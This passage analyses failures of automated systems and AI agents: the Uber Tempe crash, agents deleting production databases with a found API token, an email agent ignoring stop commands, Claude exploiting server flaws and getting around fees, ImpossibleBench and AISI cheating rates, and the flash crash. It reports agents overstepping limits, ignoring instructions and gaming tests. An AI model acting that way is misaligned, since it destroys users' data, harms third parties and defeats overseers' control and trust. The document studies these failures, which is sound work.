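| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
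| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the software relabeled the pedestrian, it treated her as an object that had just appeared. It could not calculate her speed or direction from a single position. When a label lasted long enough to give a second position, the software still misjudged her path because it had labeled her a vehicle or bicycle. Those usually travel along a lane, and she was crossing one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, but by 1.2 seconds she was too far across for that to work.

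The software was also designed to delay emergency braking. Its designers defined an emergency as a situation that needed a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a deceleration that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not sound a warning when this delay began. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

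In Tempe, the one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, which left only 0.2 seconds to alert the operator. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Removing the one-second delay would have slowed the car without stopping it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit her at 30 miles an hour or more, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. With the much looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives a little over 20 miles an hour. The software had a far better chance 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped in about 41 metres, even within Uber's original limits. The failure to predict her path therefore probably mattered more than the delay.

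A simpler system might have prevented the death. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

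Uber relied on the operator to compensate for all these limitations, and the NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

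Uber had reason to doubt this safeguard. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, of whom it dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but the designers of its path prediction had largely left this situation out. The company trained its operators to watch for such people, using motorised dummies for practice, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

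How the failure happened was harder to foresee, even though Uber had written every rule involved. Starting afresh when an object's label changes makes some sense if the old label was wrong, and waiting briefly before braking hard makes sense if false alarms are common. Nobody seems to have worked out what would happen if the label kept changing while a person walked into the car's path.

The repair was fairly simple once Uber knew what to look for. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer had the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence of what Uber could have found before the crash, because Uber already knew which situation to simulate. Nobody could have predicted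 that this woman would cross on this night, but a person crossing that road in the dark was an ordinary event.

### A live database used as a test one

Language-model agents learn about their situation mostly through text, which can leave out the most important fact. For instance, the address of a company's production customer database, the live version that real users depend on, can look much like the address of an empty database that a programmer made for practice.

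In late July 2026 the owner of a personal website gave a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in a mode called Ultracode, access to the site's production database. The owner soon complained on Reddit that the agent had wiped the entire database within ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the start of that post and dates the event to 28 July.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the owner's account in more detail. The owner was reworking some pages that compared software tools, and had let the agent read the project's files, run commands and fix database problems on its own. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a popular tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable database to work in, and the agent gave it the address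 of the production one.

The tool then behaved normally. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that older versions of Prisma used a second, "shadow" database to work out what structure the real one should have. A project keeps a history of files, called migrations, that each change the structure. On every run, Prisma emptied the shadow database and applied every migration to see the result. It did this without asking for confirmation because a shadow database is supposed to contain nothing worth keeping.

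Prisma therefore emptied all 22 tables of the live site and started rebuilding them from an out-of-date set of migrations. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and the settings for 21 comparison pages. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. After a few minutes, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then wrote that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The owner later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

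The command alone does not show that the agent mistook a production database for a test one, though people usually describe it that way. The agent may have misjudged what the database was, or it may have needed an address to complete the command and used the only one it had. A quick look at the contents would have helped in either case, because a database that contains users and reviews is unlikely to be disposable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar mix-up, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

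The owner adds in the post that weaker models had worked on the same project without wiping the database. That was little reassurance that a later model wouldn't, because the weaker models may never have run a command that needed a shadow database. One incident also cannot show that a more capable model is more dangerous.

Madden argues that such losses are "tool failures" and not really agent failures, because database tools have long left users to protect their own data. Prisma published this argument while promoting a new version, so the diagnosis was convenient, but Prisma also had to admit that its earlier versions were dangerous, which makes the argument more believable. The new version compares two written descriptions of the database without connecting to any database, so an agent can't give it the wrong address for a shadow database. This protects users even if nobody finds out why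 the agent picked the address it did.

Prisma had foreseen both the category and the mechanism. Its documentation warned users not to give the same address for the real database and the shadow one, because doing so might delete all their data. The agent's part in the mechanism was new only in that a program, and not a tired person, filled in the wrong address. Anthropic could certainly have foreseen the category, because coding agents had been deleting production databases since at least July 2025. (In some of the earlier cases, the agent had overridden a warning that stood in its way, which is a different problem from misreading the situation.)

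The owner could also have foreseen this kind of failure, and could have prevented the loss without understanding shadow databases. Read-only access to the production database would have made the command fail. But it would also have blocked the repairs the owner wanted, so giving the agent a separate copy of the database to work on would have been better.

### An instruction lost from a long conversation

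Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an agent to go through her email, using OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents that she had installed on a small computer at home. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

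She had first tried this on what she called a toy inbox, where it worked for weeks (Fortune, 2026). In her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without asking. Her screenshot shows it planning to remove everything older than 15 February except the messages on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

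Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was so large it "triggered compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's conversation approaches that limit, the software around the model can replace the older part with a shorter summary. If the summary leaves out a sentence, the model no longer has it. An instruction given at the start is among the oldest text, and a single sentence about asking first may look minor beside thousands of lines of email.

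If she is right, the weeks of successful trials could not have revealed the problem, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The real inbox differed mainly in size, which is easy to overlook because it does not seem to change the task.

Her account is first-hand, and the screenshot supports the main events, but she inferred the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something.

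Compaction also does not explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop. Those messages were new, so a summary of older text should not have removed them. A command may already have been running, and the model may not have read her messages until that command finished. One of the agent's commands included the note "keep looping until we clear everything old", which would fit this explanation. But this is a guess, and it would mean that two separate things went wrong.

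Yue had foreseen that an agent might delete email without permission. Her instruction was meant to prevent this, and she had even removed settings that might encourage it. She apparently had not foreseen that compaction could drop the instruction, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Whoever built the compaction feature must have known that a summary leaves things out, and could easily have asked what would happen if it left out a safety instruction. There is no public evidence of whether anybody at OpenClaw did.

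Her precaution failed because it was part of the operating data. The rule against deleting was in the same conversation as the emails, so shortening the conversation could remove the rule too. If the email account had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after losing the instruction.

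## What do agents do when something blocks their task?

An agent that has the data it needs and reads them correctly can still do harm when something blocks its task, such as a rejected password, an unresponsive server, or a website that charges a fee. A capable planner treats the obstacle as another problem to solve. It adds the error message to its operating data, predicts the results of other approaches, and takes the one that looks best. In extreme cases, agents have broken into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

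Whether a blocked agent stops or tries a workaround depends on how its objective values stopping. Suppose finishing the task scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the normal route has failed. A workaround with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 on average and stopping to ask is worth 0, so the agent tries the workaround. If stopping to ask scored 0.5, the agent would try only workarounds that were more likely than not to succeed. A penalty for harm would also discourage harmful workarounds, but only when the agent predicts the harm. Training that mostly rewards finished tasks would probably teach a language-model agent a similar preference for workarounds over stopping.

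Developers have trouble listing workarounds in advance because these depend on what the agent finds in the operating data. An old password in a forgotten file or a flaw in someone else's server can give the agent a workaround that the developer has never seen and the deployer may not know about.

Some obstacles are accidental, such as an expired password or a broken link. Others are deliberate restrictions, such as a fee or a rule against touching certain files. Users generally want an agent to get past accidental obstacles and respect restrictions, but the two can look identical in the data. An "access denied" message may mean that somebody mistyped a password or that somebody decided to keep the agent out. An agent can also break a restriction while trying to get around an accidental obstacle.

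### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Press accounts conflict on which credential the agent used and whose service carried out the deletion, but PocketOS's founder and the hosting company, Railway, agree on both points.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it hit a "credential mismatch", it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway.

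To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service without a person logging in. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The agent used it to send Railway one deletion command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. Deleting the volume, which held the production database, took nine seconds.

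In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. The system accepted the command as it would have one from an ordinary script.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He believed the deletion had also erased the recent backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Railway recovered the database within days. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*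 that Crane also said the data were back.

The credential mismatch that first blocked the agent was an accident, not an attempt to keep it out. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed, without checking, that only the staging environment would be affected. If so, the agent both worked around an obstacle and misread its situation, much like the agent that wiped a live website in July.

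This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during tests in which they had tried to cheat. The models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Because the models erred toward denial, a confession may well be accurate. Even so, the command that Crane and Railway both published is much better evidence than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

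### The model, the tool, the host and the customer

The model deleted something that nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic has measured this tendency in tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on those tests, gives destructive-behaviour rates of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview. The evaluators wrote the start of the model's output, which can push a model toward an action, so neither figure estimates how often a model deletes things in ordinary work.

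Cursor ran the model and passed it instructions. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy production systems. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover a hosting service. A careful programmer would have seen that the same caution applied, but a written rule does not help if the model fails to see that or ignores the rule, so Crane is right that something outside the model has to enforce such limits.

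Railway had foreseen that people might delete a volume by mistake, so anyone who deleted one through its website had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate and permanent, because Railway had built the interface for programs with scripts in mind whose writers knew what they wanted. Railway's chief executive first reacted by saying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Within a week, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

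Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that the design did not make this obvious and that the easiest choice gave too much access. But a narrower token might not have protected PocketOS. Managing web addresses for live services presumably requires access to the production environment, and Abdelwahab does not describe any limit that would have allowed address changes there but blocked storage deletion.

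PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

I think Railway was best placed to prevent the loss. A delay before permanent deletion, like an automatic shut-off in Calo's hybrid, requires designers to foresee only the category of harm, and Railway's website shows that its designers had foreseen it. How the loss would happen was harder to predict, because no company had all the relevant information. PocketOS knew where the token was and Railway knew what it could do, but neither company knew both. Cursor and Anthropic did not know about the token. Only the agent combined this information, and it did so incompletely. That does not excuse the model's choice, which would have been just as reckless on a service with no copies to restore.

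### Claude on other people's websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had done things on real websites that nobody intended, during tests and the company's own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form
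- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for reading web pages.

Most of these cases come from a review that Anthropic began in July 2026, which first looked for more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that first search. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an agent read, wrote and did) of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August, after Anthropic had begun assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

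Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. One pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the company looked for less serious behaviour only after it had checked for incidents as serious as these.

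Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) retells several of the milder cases. In one, Claude could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw elsewhere on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. In another, it found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. In a third, it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to search a database without paying the fee.

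Anthropic calls the common pattern "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". But the term covers different kinds of cases. The university's tool may just have been broken, so it was reasonable for Claude to look for another way to do the analysis, until it broke into the server. The fee was itself a restriction, so getting around it was wrong from the start.

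The false police tip does not fit the pattern well, because nothing was blocking the agent. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. On 18 July the agent wrote in the form that it might have seen somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

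The agent's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Anthropic had therefore foreseen that an agent on live websites might do something with real consequences, and tried to list the ways. A developer who relies on such a list has to foresee each way, whereas blocking the agent from sending anything, while still letting it read pages, requires foreseeing only the general risk. However, the developer then can't test whether the agent fills in forms properly.

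Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says 8 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police did not know of the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never sent to an investigator. The spam filter prevented the harm but also made it unlikely that anyone outside Anthropic would notice the tip.

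Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. It is also moving its internal agents onto infrastructure with stronger containment and changing its training, though it concedes that training alone is not yet enough. The company says its new tools blocked all the disclosed cases in a trial. Like Uber's simulated rerun of the Tempe crash, that trial used failures the company already knew about, so it gives little evidence of how well the tools would block a new workaround.

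Rijo points out that Anthropic does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate for a related case, in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and its actions affected real people and organisations. The figure applies to unusually risky conditions, because AISI had asked the model to attack something, had deliberately given it internet access, and was running it without its usual security safeguards.

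### Tasks with no honest solution

Collections of incidents leave out the times an agent met an obstacle and stopped. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that they could not pass honestly, to measure how often they cheat.

The researchers started with two existing sets of tasks. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench contains real faults in large software projects. Each task comes with a written description and automatic tests. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, one puzzle asks for the number of integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20 there are two such multiples of 3 (12 and 18), but the altered test required three. In another version of each task, they kept the correct test and added a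 contradictory one.

The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions. To check the altered SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the known correct solution and a solution that changed nothing, and threw out any task that either one passed. The final set had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 puzzles, each in both versions.

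OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles altered in the same way. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it, which technically obeyed the order not to edit the tests.

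On SWE-bench, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy than on tasks whose original versions were hard. Zhong and colleagues suggest this may be because a shortcut in a complicated project can itself take a lot of work to understand.

A small change to the instructions sometimes greatly reduced cheating. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop if a test was wrong. Under the stricter wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, the same approach lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

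The researchers then let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that called for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents had been treating an unfinished task as worth nothing. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so making it easy to stop does not work equally well for every model. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for every model but also made the agents worse at tasks they could solve without cheating. Making the tests read-only preserved most of their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still cheat in subtler ways.

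All these rates are for tasks that agents cannot finish honestly, which are probably a small share of real work. If one task in 200 were like this and an agent cheated on half of them, it would cheat on one task in 400. A company that gives its agents a million tasks would still have 2,500 cases of cheating.

### What differences between models imply

Stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. These exceptions already made it doubtful in 2025 that more capable models will inevitably cheat more.

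In AISI's security tests, a model has to find a hidden string by an approved route, and going outside the task's limits counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* says that AISI ran each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. With that many runs, a gap of one or two percentage points could easily be chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates probably is not.

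The Decoder reports that the rates in between were 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, which suggests that developers' choices affect how much an agent cheats. A developer whose model had a cheating rate of 14% would struggle to argue that all of it was unavoidable when another developer's model had little more than half that rate.

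All five models tried to cheat, however, so no developer in these results got the rate to zero. Even at 7.8%, an agent that met 10,000 situations like AISI's would try to cheat in about 780 of them. The rates also don't show what Anthropic did differently, and a model may behave well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Rates for agents working alone may also underestimate cheating by agents in teams, which can learn it from one another.

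Progress has not been steady. Forkast reported that, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any public model it had evaluated. Results from one model may not hold for the next, so developers have to test each new one.

Developers have had public evidence from these tests since at least 2025 that agents sometimes cheat when they cannot finish a task honestly, so this category of failure is clearly foreseeable. The tests also show some of the ways agents cheat, such as editing a test or looking for a way around a restriction. But no one could have predicted from them that a token for managing web addresses would be used to delete the records of a car rental business.

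### How often anyone records the damage

Nobody has a reliable count of the harm that agents do this way. Public databases depend heavily on what victims choose to publish and what journalists report. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, based on press reports. The July deletion of a live website is incident 1676. Judging by the numbering, the database added about 200 incidents between the two entries, but it covers every kind of AI harm, many unrelated to planning agents.

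The entries can also be thin or out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry, has an AI-written summary that describes the loss of all backups and significant data, but Railway recovered the database. A damage estimate that includes this entry would count data that PocketOS got back as lost.

Many of the larger incident counts come from security vendors, which sell protection against rogue agents and so gain from high numbers. They may count a blocked command or a near miss as an incident. Crane's post lists earlier accidents with Cursor, but an angry customer compiled the list to make a case, and it doesn't show how many people used Cursor without trouble.

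Other errors make the counts too low. Companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents, and victims may not notice them, as the Philadelphia police did not. Automatic monitors miss cases too. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses for cheating.

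A useful rate must also count the occasions when nothing went wrong. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. At 100 completions per task, a rate just under that limit could mean a detected attempt in up to one task in 100.

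## What happens when agents change the data they plan on?

A trading program that sells heavily can push the price down, then treat the lower price as new information about the market. This is an example of feedback, in which an agent acts, other people and programs respond, and their response becomes the agent's next input. Feedback is often useful, as when a car steers and then checks its position in the lane. It causes problems when an agent treats its own effect as independent information, or when each cycle makes the effect larger.

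Feedback also complicates testing. Developers often test an agent by itself on recorded data, which does not change in response to the agent's actions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict.

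Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, a settled pattern of how often each case turns up. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the numbers that define the model in use. A different model produces different data. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the loss, meaning the penalty for model *θ*'s error on case *z*, then the model's real performance is its average loss on the data it brings about:

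PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from D(*θ*).

When data shift, developers usually retrain the model on newer data. A stable point is a model that retraining would leave unchanged. No other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces.

An invented example shows how retraining can get there. Suppose the bank predicts the same risk for every applicant, and the true default rate is 10% plus half the predicted risk. A model trained on old loans predicts 10%. Once the bank sets its interest rates by that prediction, 15% of borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With more retraining, the predictions settle at 20%, which matches the default rate. But if each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of half a point, retraining would push the prediction up until everybody defaulted.

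The main theorem in the paper says when retraining settles down. It uses three quantities:

- *ε* is how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters move by a distance *d*, the data distribution moves by at most *εd*.
- *β* is a cap on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.
- *γ* is the least curvature of the loss, so a high *γ* means that moving away from the best model is clearly costly.

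Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between two models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, the gaps shrink toward zero and retraining converges to a single stable point. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, *γ*/*β* equals 1, so a response of 0.5 meets the condition and 1.2 does not. Without the condition, a stable point may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

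A stable model can be a bad one. The bank's model correctly predicts a 20% default rate only because its own predictions have doubled that rate. A model that predicted no risk would be wrong about the 10% who default, but its average squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model. Anyone who only checked whether predictions matched outcomes would prefer the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best one are close together if predictions affect the data weakly enough.

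The theorem needs a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is a harder limitation for planning agents. In a market, the effect of a sale depends on what earlier sales did to the order book. The condition is still a useful guide, because it also matters in a market whether feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance.

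### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The program at the centre of the flash crash followed one fixed rule and never retrained. The feedback came through the number the rule took as input.

At 2.32 p.m. in New York on May 6, 2010, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. This account comes from the joint findings that the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published in September 2010. The findings are included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length.

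Its program counted the contracts that had changed hands in the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number, without regard to price or time. Tying sales to volume is meant to make a program sell quickly in a busy market, where there are usually plenty of buyers, and slowly in a quiet one.

But volume counts every trade, and some buyers resell almost at once. The first buyers of the program's contracts included high-frequency traders, who use software to buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could have kept only a small part of what the program was selling. Every resale added to the volume, and according to CNNMoney (2010), the regulators found that the program responded to rising volume by placing more sell orders.

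An illustration with made-up figures shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and buyers resell each of the program's contracts *k* times within the next minute. Each sale then adds 1 + *k* trades to the volume that the program reads next. If *S*ₜ is the number of contracts it sells in minute *t*, then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = 1,800 + 0.09(1 + *k*)*S*ₜ.

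With *k* at 5, the multiplier is 0.54, and sales level off at about 3,900 contracts a minute. With *k* at 12, the multiplier is 1.17, and sales rise from 1,800 contracts in the first minute to about 12,600 in the fifth. Sales grow without limit once the multiplier, 0.09(1 + *k*), exceeds 1, which happens when *k* is a little over 10. In a real market *k* would vary from minute to minute, and this program had only 75,000 contracts to sell.

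By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000. At 28 seconds past 2.45, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place and cancel orders. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares went on falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 level.

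### How far the program caused the crash

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied responsibility. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes its statement that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the E-mini had risen during its trade.

The exchange, CME Group (2010), took the same side, pointing out that the program did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2.45 p.m. CME puts the whole sale at about twenty minutes, so the program must have sold those 40,000 roughly twice as fast as the first 35,000, and the price rose anyway. The program's selling was evidently not enough to bring the market down when buyers were present.

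CME also says that the program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, which is a smaller share of the current minute's volume when trading accelerates. But volume would have had to grow by more than 80% every minute to explain the whole gap between 9% and 5%, so the delay probably accounts for only part of it.

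Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs buy futures from a large seller and immediately sell matching shares elsewhere, which connects the seller with buyers in other markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that when arbitrageurs stop, a large seller can sell only to buyers in the same market. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale* offers evidence that this link broke down on 6 May, though it calls the evidence only "suggestive".

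In 2015 the CFTC alleged that Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in Britain, had also "directly contributed" to the crash by placing large sell orders that he never meant to fill, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. If the allegation is true, the crash was partly the result of an attack on the market.

I think the program made a fragile market worse but could not have caused the crash alone. The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before it.

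Testing the program alone would almost certainly have missed the loop, because in a test on recorded prices and volumes, nobody resells the contracts from the program's simulated sales, so *k* is zero. Past trades were no better guide, since firms like Waddell & Reed may make hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble, according to Nautilus. A simulation that included other trading programs could have produced runaway selling, but only if its designers had assumed enough reselling.

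However, anyone could see without a test that a program that ignores price will keep selling at any price. A minimum price would have removed that danger whatever the value of *k*. The five-second pause worked similarly, because it depended on the price movement and not on who was selling or why.

### Many copies of one agent

The programs in the flash crash had different owners and different rules. When a company runs hundreds of copies of the same agent, one unusual event can make them all act the same way at once.

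On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

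By Waymo's account, this worked for about five hours. At around 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. But according to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency director told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. One of the director's staff spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

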